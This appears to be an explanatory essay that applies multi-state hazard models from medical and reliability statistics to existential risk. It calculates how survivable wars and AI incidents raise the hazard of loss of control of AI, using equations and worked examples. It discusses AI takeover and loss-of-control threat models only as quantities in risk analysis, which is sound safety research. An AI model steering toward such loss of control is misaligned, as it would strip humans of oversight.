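# Multi-state and time-varying hazard models of AI failures that raise each other's likelihood

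## Hazard rates, states and the risk from several routes

A multi-state hazard model describes something that moves between a small number of states, with a different rate of danger in each. Medical statisticians use such models to follow patients from health through illness to death. The same mathematics can describe a world that moves between calm periods, wars and serious AI accidents, and that may end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a loss from which civilisation never recovers. This matters for calculating the total risk if a war or an AI incident that humanity survives makes other disasters more likely.

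Risk analysts usually begin with a list of *routes*, or separate ways to reach catastrophe, such as loss of control of AI, misuse of AI, or war. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, a 2022 essay on the EA Forum (a discussion site of the effective altruism movement), criticises them for then treating the routes as nearly independent and giving each its own number. Independence is hard to defend, at least for AI. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine four routes and find links among them: competition may weaken safeguards, failures inside organisations may widen access to dangerous systems, and misuse may involve systems that act on their own. Their function for combining the four routes is only a placeholder.

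### How one disaster can raise the risk of another

War, or even a long stand-off, could plausibly raise other risks in several ways. It makes governments less willing to cooperate on other dangers. *Great power conflict*, a briefing by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, cites two cases from 2022: China withdrew from climate talks with the United States over Taiwan, and Russia's delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention after the invasion of Ukraine. Rivals who fear falling behind may neglect safety to develop a technology faster. International institutions lose authority. A large attack can also knock out power grids and communications, weakening the response to the next emergency. Some of these effects occur without any fighting. Cold War rivalry kept the Soviet bioweapons programme going for decades, and accidental releases from its laboratories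 killed dozens of people.

For AI, the idea of accumulating damage comes from Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which distinguishes two hypotheses. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a system far more capable than people. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions wear down society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

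Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulation with a scenario set in 2040. Disinformation has ruined public trust, trading algorithms have made markets unstable, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, causing a blackout that a world without this earlier damage might have got through. Markets crash and riots follow. Distrust keeps governments from restoring order or acting together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

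A scenario shows only that a sequence of events is conceivable. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier societies collapsed without ending civilisation, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed. But the objection is about permanent damage, and the pandemic is better evidence of rapid spread than of permanence. Kasirzadeh also says that researchers still need to build dynamic models of these feedbacks and check them against historical data. A multi-state hazard model is about the simplest model of this kind.

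In such a model, a decisive catastrophe is a direct jump from calm to disaster, while an accumulative one passes through worsening conditions first. Real cases may mix the two. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses "decisive" for sudden failures of interconnected systems, but adds that the vulnerability builds up before the triggering incident. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) treats events and trajectories as compatible ways of examining risk. Some risks may matter mainly because of their effect on others. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one respondent called interactions among many AI agents "more a catalyst of other risks" than a risk in themselves.

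### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

The *hazard rate* of an event is the chance per unit of time that it happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Few people die at 105 because few reach that age, but the hazard rate of death at 105 is very high because it counts only those who do. Demographers call this rate the force of mortality, and engineers call it the failure rate. Work on AI safety also uses "hazard" in a different sense, for a potential source of harm. In one scenario of *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, the hazard is the existence of AI that is capable at many tasks.

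The *cumulative hazard*, H, is the hazard rate added up over a period. A constant rate of 0.001 a year for 100 years gives H = 0.1. To turn H into a probability, cut the period into short intervals. The chance of getting through one interval is 1 minus the small hazard in it, and the chance of getting through them all is the product of those chances. As the intervals shrink, the product approaches e to the power minus H, where e is about 2.718. Hence:

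probability that the event happens = 1 − e^(−H)

The formula can also convert a risk per century into a constant yearly rate. If the risk is 10 percent, e^(−H) is 0.9, so H is about 0.1054 and the rate is about 0.00105 a year. Dividing 10 percent by 100 gives 0.001 a year, which is slightly too low and produces a risk of 9.5 percent over the century. The error grows with the risk. A 50 percent risk per century requires a rate of 0.0069 a year, but dividing by 100 gives 0.005, which produces a risk of only 39 percent.

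### States, transitions and the Markov property

*The Utility of Multistate Models* (Le-Rademacher, Therneau and Ou, 2022) explains the standard vocabulary with the illness-death model. A patient starts out healthy, may fall ill, and may die whether healthy or ill. Healthy, ill and dead are the *states*. The first two are *transient* because patients can leave them, while death is terminal, or *absorbing*. Each possible move has a *transition intensity*, the hazard rate of going from one state to another. The basic model has three (healthy to ill, healthy to dead, ill to dead), and a fourth if patients can recover.

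When the model is applied to global risk, calm takes the place of health. A *shock*, meaning a survivable event such as a limited war or a serious AI incident, moves the world into a *raised-hazard state*, in which at least one route to catastrophe has a higher hazard rate than in calm. The *hazard multiplier* is a route's hazard rate after the shock divided by its rate in calm. The *recovery rate* is the transition intensity back to calm. The *terminal event* is an existential catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki include extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive and may prosper but have no lasting say over their future. With only three states, the equations have an exact solution. Unlike this model, event trees, the branching diagrams more common in risk analysis, fix the order of events in advance.

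Medical data show why each state needs its own rates, since a single average can hide differences between states. In one study that Le-Rademacher and colleagues summarise, fatty liver disease roughly doubled the risk of death among people with no related metabolic conditions (a ratio of 2.16), but among people who already had three such conditions the ratio was 1.08, statistically indistinguishable from no effect.

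Recovery makes it harder to tell what caused a death. Matsena Zingoni, Chirwa and colleagues (2021), in *A review of multistate modelling approaches in monitoring disease progression*, fitted a three-state model to data from 5,596 HIV patients in Zimbabwe. The states were undetectable virus, detectable virus and death, and patients could move back and forth between the first two. The records gave each patient's state only at the start of treatment and a year later. A patient who began with undetectable virus and died may have died directly or after a rebound, and the model allows for both paths. Catastrophes can be hard to attribute for the same reason. If people lose control of AI in the aftermath of a war, one analyst could reasonably classify the outcome as an AI catastrophe and another as a war catastrophe.

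Most multi-state models assume that what happens next depends only on the present state and date, not on how or when the subject reached that state. This is the *Markov property*, which Matsena Zingoni and colleagues describe as "memory loss". Applied to the world, the assumption is not believable if taken literally. It would mean that, on any given date, a war that ended last month and one that ended 20 years ago imply the same risk, provided the world is still in the raised-hazard state.

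Modellers can relax the assumption. Bluhmki, Putter and colleagues (2019), in *Bootstrapping complex time‐to‐event data without individual patient data*, note that a transition intensity may also depend on the time spent in a state or on the number of earlier visits to it. Modellers can also split the raised-hazard state into an early and a late phase. Both approaches need more numbers, which are harder to get here than in medicine. Le-Rademacher and colleagues warn that a transition may be impossible to model reliably if only about five subjects or fewer have made it. World history is a single subject, with many transitions to war but none to the terminal state.

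### Constant, calendar-dependent and state-dependent hazards

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard. 80,000 Hours counts about two wars between great powers per century over the past 500 years, or roughly 2 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one such war in 80 years is about 80 percent, not the 160 percent found by adding up the yearly risks. 80,000 Hours cautions in the same briefing that the real risk is neither constant nor independent from year to year. Nuclear deterrence, democracy and trade may have lowered it since 1945, although a constant 2 percent risk would still leave a 20 percent chance of 80 years without such a war by luck alone.

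A hazard can also change with calendar time, rising as AI systems become more capable or falling as safeguards improve, on a schedule that shocks do not alter. If a route's rate is 0.0005 a year for 50 years and about 0.0016 a year for the next 50, H again comes to about 0.105 and the risk over the century is again 10 percent. The century's total risk depends only on the accumulated hazard, although the timing affects who is alive to face the danger.

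State-dependent hazards are harder to handle because nobody knows in advance when a shock will come or how long its effects will last. In an invented example, the hazard rate for loss of control of AI is 0.001 a year in calm and 0.005 after a war. The recovery rate is 0.05 a year, so the raised-hazard state lasts 20 years on average. A century spent entirely in calm has H = 0.1 and a risk of 9.5 percent, while a century with one 20-year spell of raised hazard has H = 0.18 and a risk of 16.5 percent. The overall risk is the average over all such histories, weighted by probability.

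This averaging can hide the mechanism. Bluhmki and colleagues derive the death rate for a group of patients whose individual rates rise by a fixed factor after an exposure. At any time, the group's rate is an average of the lower and higher rates, weighted by the shares of survivors who are unexposed and exposed. The group's rate therefore drifts over time, and someone who sees only that rate could mistake the effect of the exposure for a trend. A single yearly figure for AI risk has the same problem because it may already include the danger that wars add.

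### The plain sum and the independence total

To judge whether routes reinforce one another, we can compare the total risk with either of two baselines. The *plain sum* adds the separate probabilities. The *independence total* is the probability of catastrophe if no route affects another, which is 1 minus the product of the chances of avoiding each. Suppose that war alone would bring a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe this century, and AI alone a 20 percent risk. The plain sum is 30 percent, and the independence total is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent.

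If two independent routes to catastrophe carry risks of 10 and 20 percent, the combined risk is 28 percent. The plain sum is 30 percent because it counts twice the 2 percent of cases in which both routes would have led to catastrophe. Some cases overlap whenever both risks are above zero, so the total under independence is always below the plain sum. The difference hardly matters for two risks of 1 percent, which combine to 1.99 percent, but risks of 50 and 60 percent combine to 80 percent, while their plain sum is an impossible 110 percent.

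Cumulative hazards, unlike probabilities, add up when routes are independent. In the example, 0.1054 and 0.2231 sum to 0.3285, which converts to a probability of 28 percent. The result is the same if the rates change over time on a known schedule, so growing danger from AI over the century cannot by itself raise the total risk above what independence gives.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which opposes a race to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), uses this logic to argue that several independent risks together make catastrophe more probable. The inference is sound, but one of the risks is preventive war, which a country starts to stop a rival from getting the technology first. Such a war seems unlikely to leave the other risks unchanged.

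A *superadditive total* is a total probability of catastrophe larger than the sum of the probabilities the routes would have if each were present alone. With the figures above, that means more than 30 percent. A total of 29 percent would point to some reinforcement, since independence gives 28, but it would not be superadditive. The sum is a demanding threshold because the chance that at least one of two events happens cannot exceed the sum of their individual chances, however strongly they are correlated. A total above 30 percent therefore requires the combination of routes to produce catastrophes that neither route would have produced alone.

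The risk from AI "alone" is hard to isolate in practice, because people who estimate the risk from AI normally have in mind the actual world, wars included. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines an *existential risk factor* as anything that increases the probability of existential catastrophe. The philosopher Toby Ord, author of *The Precipice* (2020), measures a factor by asking how much risk would disappear without it. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six, and guessed in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, that a guarantee against great-power war would remove about a tenth of that risk. The contributions of different factors overlap. If a catastrophe requires both a war and poor oversight of AI, removing either one prevents it, so adding their contributions would count the same reduction twice.

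Ord doubts that "double catastrophes" contribute much. Two independent events with a chance of one in 100 each coincide only once in 10,000 times, and Ord had trouble finding plausible numbers that made such combinations important. That arithmetic is right for two rare disasters, but not every shock is rare. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a war between great powers before 2050 at about one in three. The size of the risk that the shock raises matters just as much. Ord allows that ordinary strain from climate change might raise the largest risks, such as AI, by a tenth. Raising a one-in-ten risk by a tenth adds a full percentage point, whereas a tenfold increase in a risk of one in 10,000 adds less than a tenth of a point.

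## How a survivable shock makes the total exceed the sum

Survivable shocks can add a great deal to the total risk, but an analyst who lists only terminal events will leave them out. A model with three states and three rates is enough to show the effect.

### The three-state model

In this example, the catastrophe is loss of control of AI and the shock is a war that humanity survives. The world starts in calm, where the hazard rate of catastrophe is *a* per year. Shocks arrive at rate *s* and move the world into the raised-hazard state, where the hazard rate is *b*. The hazard multiplier is *b* divided by *a*. For now, the world cannot return to calm, and a second shock changes nothing.

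Let C, R and X be the probabilities that the world is in calm, in the raised-hazard state and in catastrophe at time t. Calm loses probability to both of the other states, the raised-hazard state gains from calm and loses to catastrophe, and catastrophe only gains:

dC/dt = −(s + a)C

dR/dt = sC − bR

dX/dt = aC + bR

The right-hand sides add to zero because the world is always in exactly one of the states. The equation for calm is the ordinary hazard formula with two ways out, so the chance that the world is still in calm after T years is e^(−(s+a)T).

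To be in the raised-hazard state at time T, the world must stay in calm until some date u, suffer a shock then, and avoid catastrophe for the remaining T − u years. Multiplying these three factors and adding up over every possible date u gives R. *Power Analysis for Population-Based Longitudinal Studies Investigating Gene-Environment Interactions in Chronic Diseases* uses the same integral for the chance that a patient has fallen ill and is still alive. With constant rates it comes to:

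R(T) = [s/(s + a − b)] × [e^(−bT) − e^(−(s+a)T)]

The chance of avoiding catastrophe for T years is the sum of C and R:

S(T) = e^(−(s+a)T) + [s/(s + a − b)] × [e^(−bT) − e^(−(s+a)T)]

As a check, the formula reduces to e^(−aT), the survival probability for a single constant hazard, if shocks never happen (s = 0) or make no difference (b = a).

When s + a equals b, the fraction's denominator and the bracket beside it are both zero, so the formula is undefined, although the risk still has a definite value. Taking the limit as b approaches s + a gives R(T) = sT × e^(−bT), and so S(T) = (1 + sT) × e^(−bT). With a = 0.01, s = 0.03 and b = 0.04, the risk over 20 years is 28.1 percent. Von Cube, Schumacher and Wolkewitz (2017), in *Basic parametric analysis for a multi-state model in hospital epidemiology*, derive both versions of the formula for patients who may catch an infection in hospital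 and then either die or go home.

### A 20-year example

This example uses a = 0.01, s = 0.05, b = 0.04 and T = 20 years. The rates are illustrative, and large enough to make the effects easy to see. With these values, a war quadruples the hazard rate of losing control of AI, and wars occur once every 20 years on average.

Here s + a is 0.06 and s/(s + a − b) is 2.5. After 20 years, the chance of still being in the calm state is e^(−1.2), or 0.301, and the chance of being in the raised-hazard state is 2.5 × (0.449 − 0.301), or 0.370. The sum is a 67.2 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, which leaves a 32.8 percent risk. If wars did not raise the hazard, the risk would be 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18.1 percent. A world that began in the raised-hazard state would face a 55.1 percent risk.

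It helps to separate the catastrophes that follow a shock from those that do not. Manevski, Putter and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating relative survival in multi-state models*, do this for transplant patients by treating death before a relapse and death after it as separate final states. In the example, 11.6 of the 32.8 percentage points come directly from calm and 21.2 come after a war. The rise in hazard accounts for 14.7 of those 21.2 points. The other 6.5 would have come after a war even without the rise, because the ordinary hazard continues.

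Looking only at histories in which no war happens badly understates the effect of war in this example. The risk of catastrophe among those histories is 27.9 percent, but it would be 18.1 percent if wars could not happen at all. The figures differ because a catastrophe in year three rules out a war in year ten, so histories that end early make up too large a share of the histories without a war. Von Cube and colleagues use the equivalent comparison, between all patients and those who stay uninfected, to calculate the share of deaths due to infection. In a hospital the method becomes accurate in the long run, since every patient eventually dies or goes home, but the world has no equivalent of discharge. Applied here, the comparison would attribute about 15 percent of the risk to war, whereas setting the effect of war to zero removes about 45 percent.

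Using an average hazard causes a smaller error. If we ignore catastrophe, the world spends an average of about 7.4 of the 20 years in the raised-hazard state, which gives an average cumulative hazard of 0.421. Converting that to a probability gives 34.3 percent, more than the correct 32.8. In *Explicit computations for some Markov modulated counting processes*, Mandjes and Spreij (2016) model company defaults with a hazard that depends on a changing background state, such as the economy. They avoid this error by calculating e^(−H) for each possible history before taking the average. The order matters because extra hazard adds less to the risk when the risk is already high. A history with an early war builds up a lot of hazard, but it can contain at most one catastrophe.

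The model also assumes that danger builds up with time, which may be only partly true of AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates *state hazard*, which builds up each month that a system of a given capability is in the world, from *step hazard*, which comes with each advance to a stronger system. Step hazard depends on how far developers advance, not how fast. Suppose a war sets off a race that squeezes ten years of advances into five. The yearly step hazard doubles, but the total step hazard stays the same over any period that would have included all those advances anyway. A permanently higher *b* would then overstate the effect of the war. The race could still raise the total hazard by leaving less time for safety research, which in Gan's model lowers the hazard of every later system. A modeller who sets *b* above *a* therefore has to specify whether the war adds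 danger or only brings it forward.

### When the total exceeds the sum

So far in this model, war has only raised the risk from AI, but a war can also be an existential catastrophe itself. Let *w* be the yearly hazard of such a war, set at 0.002 in both the calm and the raised-hazard state. Medical models often add a hazard in the same way. Manevski and colleagues treat a patient's hazard of death as the sum of a part due to the disease and a part shared with the general population. In *Bayesian multistate modelling of incomplete chronic disease burden data*, Jackson, Zapata-Diomedi and Woodcock (2021) assume that deaths from other causes do not depend on whether a person has the disease.

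Because *w* is the same in both states, it simply multiplies the survival probability by e^(−wT). Over 20 years the results are:

- War alone, with no risk from AI, gives 3.9 percent.
- AI alone, with no wars, gives 18.1 percent.
- The plain sum of the two is 22.0 percent, and the independence total is 21.3 percent.
- The combined model gives 35.5 percent.

The total exceeds the sum by about 13.4 percentage points, so it is superadditive. Epidemiologists test pairs of risk factors for the same pattern, but they first subtract the background risk of the disease, as *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* explains. In the example, the background risk is zero because the model has no catastrophe when both AI and war are absent.

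The excess over the sum equals the interaction minus the overlap. The interaction is the probability of a catastrophe that happens only because a war raised the AI hazard. It equals [e^(−aT) − S(T)] × e^(−wT), or 14.1 percentage points here. The overlap is the probability that the plain sum counts twice. It equals (1 − e^(−aT)) × (1 − e^(−wT)), or 0.7 points. The total exceeds the sum only if the interaction is larger than the overlap, but it exceeds the independence total whenever b > a and there is some chance of a shock. If shocks make the world more careful, so that b < a, the total falls below even the independence total.

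For short periods, the condition becomes simpler. After t years the chance that a shock has happened is about st, so the average AI hazard is about a + s(b − a)t. Adding this up over T years, and including the terminal hazard of war, gives a cumulative hazard of about (a + w)T + s(b − a)T²/2. When H is small, 1 − e^(−H) is close to H − H²/2, so:

combined total ≈ (a + w)T + [s(b − a) − (a + w)²]T²/2

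plain sum ≈ (a + w)T − (a² + w²)T²/2

excess over the sum ≈ [s(b − a)/2 − aw]T²

The interaction term in the last line is the chance of a shock multiplied by the extra risk that follows it. The chance of a shock within T years is about sT. On average it comes halfway through, leaving T/2 years in which the hazard is higher by b − a, so the interaction is about s(b − a)T²/2. The overlap term is the chance that AI and war would each cause a catastrophe. Those chances are about aT and wT, so the overlap is about awT². With the example's rates, the interaction coefficient is 0.00075 and the overlap coefficient is 0.00002.

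Rearranging the condition shows how large the hazard multiplier must be:

b/a > 1 + 2w/s

The ratio of the rate of terminal wars to the rate of survivable ones, w/s, is 1 to 25 here, so over a short period any multiplier above 1.08 makes the total exceed the sum. Over the full 20 years, the exact threshold is about 1.12. If terminal wars were as common as survivable ones, the multiplier would have to exceed 3. The threshold does not depend on *a*, but the size of the excess does.

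So if most shocks are survivable, even a small rise in hazard makes the total exceed the sum, but the excess may be too small to matter. Over 20 years in the example, the total exceeds the sum by only 0.4 percentage points with a multiplier of 1.2, and by 13.4 points with a multiplier of 4.

The excess starts out tiny and grows with the square of time. The next table compares the exact excess with the short-period formula.

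| Period | Plain sum | Combined total | Exact excess (points) | Short-period formula (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.19% | 1.26% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 5 years | 5.9% | 7.4% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 years | 11.5% | 16.4% | 4.9 | 7.3 |
| 20 years | 22.0% | 35.5% | 13.4 | 29.2 |

The interaction barely affects an estimate for the first year, because a shock probably has not happened yet, and if it has, it has had little time to do harm. Extrapolating from such an estimate is therefore risky. Someone who correctly put the first-year risk at 1.26 percent and assumed the same risk every year would get 22.5 percent over 20 years, while the true figure in the model is 35.5 percent. Asking experts directly about a longer period avoids this problem if they account for possible shocks.

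At 20 years the short-period formula gives more than twice the true excess, and it becomes unreliable well before then. It leaves out two facts: the chance of a shock levels off, and a world can suffer only one existential catastrophe. Over very long periods, comparing the total with the plain sum stops being useful. After 50 years the combined total is 76.1 percent and the sum is 48.9 percent. After about 139 years the sum exceeds the total, and it then rises above 100 percent. The interaction is still present, but the overlap has become very large, so the independence total is the better baseline for long periods.

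### How recovery reduces the excess

The model so far treats every shock as permanent. Jackson and colleagues use a three-state model in which patients can also recover, though in their version only people who have the disease can die of it. Adding a recovery rate *r* to the model of war and AI changes two of the equations:

dC/dt = −(s + a)C + rR

dR/dt = sC − (b + r)R

The solution is again a combination of two exponentials. Let k = s + a + b + r and m = sb + ab + ar. Then define two decay rates, x = [k − √(k² − 4m)]/2 and y = [k + √(k² − 4m)]/2. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is:

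S(T) = [(y − a)e^(−xT) − (x − a)e^(−yT)]/(y − x)

Suppose r = 0.5 a year, so the raised-hazard state would last two years on average if no catastrophe cut it short. With the other rates from the first example, x is 0.0126 and y is 0.5874. The risk from AI over 20 years is then 21.9 percent, down from 32.8 percent without recovery. It would be 18.1 percent if wars had no effect, so recovery removes about three quarters of the added risk. Slower recovery helps much less. The risk is 27.7 percent if the raised-hazard state lasts ten years on average, and 29.8 percent if it lasts 20.

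The total can still exceed the plain sum when recovery is fast. With an average recovery time of two years, adding back the terminal war hazard of 0.002 gives a total of 25.0 percent, about 3 points above the plain sum.

Recovery also changes how the added risk grows. Without recovery, wars add 5.2 percentage points to the AI risk after 10 years and 14.7 after 20. With recovery after two years on average, they add 1.9 and 3.8, so doubling the period only doubles the effect. The T² formula does not contain *r*. It describes the start of the process, before recovery has had time to matter, and with a two-year recovery it becomes inaccurate within a couple of years.

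Over longer periods, the effect of a shock depends on how much hazard it adds before the world recovers, which is the increase in the hazard rate times its average duration, or (b − a)/r. In the example, this is 0.03 a year for two years, or 0.06. A war that raised the AI hazard by only 30 percent, from 0.01 to 0.013, would add the same amount if the effect lasted 20 years on average and the period was long enough for it to run its course. Weakened institutions could therefore add as much risk as a short, acute crisis, and an analyst who looks only at the crisis would miss that risk.

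If the world switches between states quickly compared with the rates of catastrophe, the overall hazard is close to an average of the hazards in each state, weighted by the long-run share of time spent there. Mandjes and Spreij prove this for the limit of ever faster switching. With s = 0.05 and r = 0.5, the world spends one eleventh of its time in the raised-hazard state, so the average hazard is about 0.0127 a year and the 20-year risk is about 22.5 percent. The exact risk is 21.9 percent, which is lower mainly because the world starts in the calm state. Mandjes and Spreij caution that rapid switching is unrealistic for the state of an economy, and wars and institutions probably change even more slowly, so the approximation is best used for brief shocks.

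The invented century-long example given earlier can now include recovery. The AI hazard is 0.001 a year in calm and 0.005 after a war, and recovery takes 20 years on average. If wars arrive at 2 percent a year, the historical rate from 80,000 Hours, the risk over the century is 17.7 percent, nearly double the 9.5 percent in permanent calm. Without any recovery it would be 27.2 percent.

### The matrix form

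With more than a few states, it is easier to put the rates in a matrix. Each row represents a state the world can leave, and each entry off the diagonal is the rate of moving from the row's state to the column's state. The entry on the diagonal is minus the total rate of leaving, including to catastrophe. For the model with recovery, the rows of the matrix M are (−(s + a), s) and (r, −(b + r)). The probability of catastrophe within T years is then:

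1 − α e^(MT) **1**

Here α is a row of starting probabilities, which is (1, 0) for a world that begins in calm, and **1** is a column of ones that adds up the chances of being in any state other than catastrophe. The matrix exponential e^(MT), which software can compute directly, means I + MT + (MT)²/2 + (MT)³/6 and so on, where I is the identity matrix. *Assessing continuous common-shock risk through matrix distributions* (Bladt, Peralta and Yslas, 2025) uses this formula for insurance risks that share a common shock. It groups the states into those before the shock and those after it, and a block of zeros in the matrix rules out any return to the first group. The model also rules out a final loss before the shock. A model of existential risk has to drop that restriction, since AI could cause a catastrophe in a world that has seen no war.

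The powers of T in the series correspond to chains of moves. A catastrophe that can happen only after a war takes at least two moves, which is why the interaction first appears in the T² term. A chain of three moves first appears in the T³ term, so a one-year estimate is even less likely to detect it.

### Two routes that raise each other's hazards

Influence may also run in both directions. A war may weaken AI safety, and a serious AI incident may make a war more likely or more destructive. Herbertsson and Rootzén (2007), in *Pricing k-th-to-default Swaps under Default Contagion*, model such mutual influence among companies. Each company has a basic hazard rate of default, which jumps whenever another company defaults, by a fixed amount that depends on the pair of companies. The jump can be negative, for example when a company gains from a competitor's failure.

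After one company defaults, others can still default, but an existential catastrophe ends the process. Two routes to catastrophe can therefore raise each other's hazards only through events that humanity survives, so each route in the model needs both a survivable shock and a terminal event.

The extended example keeps the same rates of AI catastrophe (0.01), terminal war (0.002) and survivable war (0.05), and adds survivable AI incidents, which also arrive at 0.05 a year. A survivable war still quadruples the hazard of an AI catastrophe, and a survivable AI incident quadruples the hazard of a terminal war. Each kind of survivable shock also doubles the rate of the other kind. Without recovery, the rates per year are as follows.

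| From | Calm | After a war | After an AI incident | After both | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | −0.112 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.012 |
| After a war | 0 | −0.142 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.042 |
| After an AI incident | 0 | 0 | −0.118 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| After both | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.048 | 0.048 |

The first four columns of numbers form M, and the last column gives the combined hazard of catastrophe in each state. After a war, for example, that hazard is 0.04 from AI plus 0.002 from war.

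Over 20 years the matrix formula gives a 40.3 percent risk of catastrophe. The plain sum is still 22.0 percent, because the risk from each route alone has not changed. If wars raise the AI hazard and nothing else interacts, the total is 35.5 percent. Letting AI incidents raise the terminal hazard of war increases it to 38.2 percent, and letting each kind of shock make the other more frequent increases it to 40.3 percent. Most of the excess comes from the one-way effect of war on AI, because it multiplies the larger hazard. Quadrupling the AI hazard of 0.01 adds 0.03 a year, while quadrupling the war hazard of 0.002 adds only 0.006.

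In *Developing prediction models to estimate the risk of two survival outcomes*, Pate, Sperrin and colleagues (2023) used simulations to compare ways of predicting whether a patient will develop two conditions. One of their simulated populations came from a multi-state model in which getting either condition changed the hazard of the other. Multiplying the separate risks often underestimated the chance of getting both. In a scenario with a 10 percent risk of each condition, multiplying each person's risks gave an average of 1.25 percent for both, while the true figure was 1.875 percent.

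In this comparison, linking the routes lowers the total. If each condition has an overall risk of 10 percent, a greater chance of having both means a smaller chance of having at least one, 18.1 percent instead of 18.75 percent. The overall 10 percent already includes any cases that the other condition helped to cause, just as ordinary estimates of AI risk may already include the effects of war.

Larger systems quickly become hard to handle. Herbertsson and Rootzén need a state for every combination of defaulted companies, so ten companies require 1,024 states, or 9,864,101 if the order of the defaults also matters. A model with only a handful of routes can track order, and sometimes it should, because an AI incident during a war may affect governments differently from a war that breaks out over an AI incident.

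If the rates also change with calendar time, for instance as AI becomes more capable, a single matrix exponential generally no longer works. Manevski and colleagues use the *product integral*, which divides the period into very short steps, multiplies the rate matrix for each step by the step's length, adds the identity matrix, and multiplies the results in order. Summing the rates first and taking one exponential, as one can for a single hazard, can give the wrong answer because the order of events matters. A war just before a dangerous period for AI does more harm than a war just after it, even if the same rates apply for the same number of years in both cases.

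Bladt and colleagues note that matrix models of this type, given enough states, can approximate any distribution of the time until absorption as closely as desired. This flexibility is both a strength and a weakness for modelling existential risk, because many different sets of states and rates produce nearly the same curve of total risk over time. In some of them, war has no effect on AI risk and a hidden shared cause drives both. Matching an estimate of total risk therefore cannot confirm that shocks raise hazards. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that evidence for one step in a sequence of failures does not automatically support the entire pathway. Each rate that a modeller sets above zero, and each multiplier above one, needs its own evidence.

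## Shared causes, chains of events and protective responses

The three-state model makes strong assumptions: a war directly raises the hazard of an AI catastrophe, the increase stays constant until the world recovers, and a second war adds nothing. Real disasters may instead share a cause, set off chains of further disasters, or frighten governments into taking better precautions. Some of these possibilities raise the total risk and others lower it, but they can be hard to tell apart in a record where wars and AI incidents cluster.

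### Failures that change the odds for what remains

In 1961 J. E. Freund published a model of a system with two components. While both work, component A fails at rate α and component B at rate β. If B fails first, A's rate changes to α′, and if A fails first, B's rate changes to β′. *Freund's (1961) Bivariate Extension of the Exponential Distribution*, a page in the documentation for the statistics package VGAM, gives the engines of a two-engine plane and a person's two kidneys as examples.

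Engineers call such arrangements load-sharing systems, because the survivor has to take over the work of the component that failed. In *A Bivariate Load Sharing Model*, Kundu traces the idea to a study of textiles and lists later uses in generators, pumps and the cables of suspension bridges. Kundu's *load factor* is the survivor's new failure rate divided by its old one, so it plays the same role as the hazard multiplier. It is above 1 when the failure raises the survivor's failure rate and below 1 when the failure lowers it, which can happen if the failure releases resources to the survivor.

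The effect of the load factor depends on whether the system can work with only one component. Suppose that a treaty limiting dangerous AI and a technical monitoring scheme each fail at a rate of 0.02 a year, and that a catastrophe follows only when both have failed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail within 20 years is 10.9 percent. If the first failure doubles the failure rate of the remaining safeguard, the chance is 19.1 percent. If people respond to the first failure by protecting the remaining safeguard, and this halves its failure rate, the chance is 5.8 percent.

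If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, the load factor does not affect the risk. The first failure arrives at rate α + β regardless of α′ and β′, so the chance of at least one failure in 20 years is 55.1 percent in all three cases. Existential catastrophes are terminal events, for which one failure is enough, so a Freund-type link between two of them leaves the total risk the same as if they were independent.

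Freund's model also shows why a correlation is a poor test for such links. The covariance of the two lifetimes is:

(α′β′ − αβ) / [α′β′(α + β)²]

If B's failure doubles A's failure rate and A's failure halves B's, then α′β′ equals αβ and the covariance is zero, even though each failure strongly affects the other component. According to the VGAM documentation, estimating the four rates separately requires data from some systems in which A failed first and some in which B did.

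### Shocks that hit several routes at once

A jet engine can explode and destroy the engine next to it. Marshall and Olkin (1966), in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, use this example for a model in which components do not influence each other's failure rates but may fail together. Three kinds of fatal shock arrive independently: one destroys the first component, at rate λ₁, another destroys the second, at rate λ₂, and a shared shock destroys both, at rate λ₁₂. The chance that the first component lasts beyond time s and the second beyond time t is:

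e^(−λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂ max(s, t))

Taken separately, the first component fails at rate λ₁ + λ₁₂ and the second at rate λ₂ + λ₁₂. The chance that at least one fails depends on λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₁₂, which includes the rate of the shared shock, λ₁₂, only once.

For existential risk, a shared shock is a catastrophe that belongs to two routes, such as a war that autonomous weapons continue after people have tried to stop it. Suppose that war and loss of control of AI each have a terminal hazard of 0.01 a year, and that these joint catastrophes account for 0.004 of each. The combined hazard is 0.006 + 0.006 + 0.004 = 0.016 a year, which gives a 27.4 percent risk over 20 years. An analyst who assumes independence adds the two hazards to get 0.02 a year, which counts the joint catastrophes twice and gives a 33.0 percent risk.

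Marshall and Olkin prove in general that, if we hold each component's own failure rate fixed, the chance that both survive is always higher with shared shocks than with independence. *Impact of dependence on some multivariate risk indicators* (2015) writes this chance as the product of the separate survival chances multiplied by e^(λ₁₂ min(s, t)), a factor that cannot be below 1. A system that needs both components is therefore more likely to survive with shared shocks, and a system that needs only one is less likely to. Humanity has to avoid every terminal event, so shared shocks lower the total risk. With the rates above, the error from assuming independence peaks at 8.2 percentage points after about 56 years.

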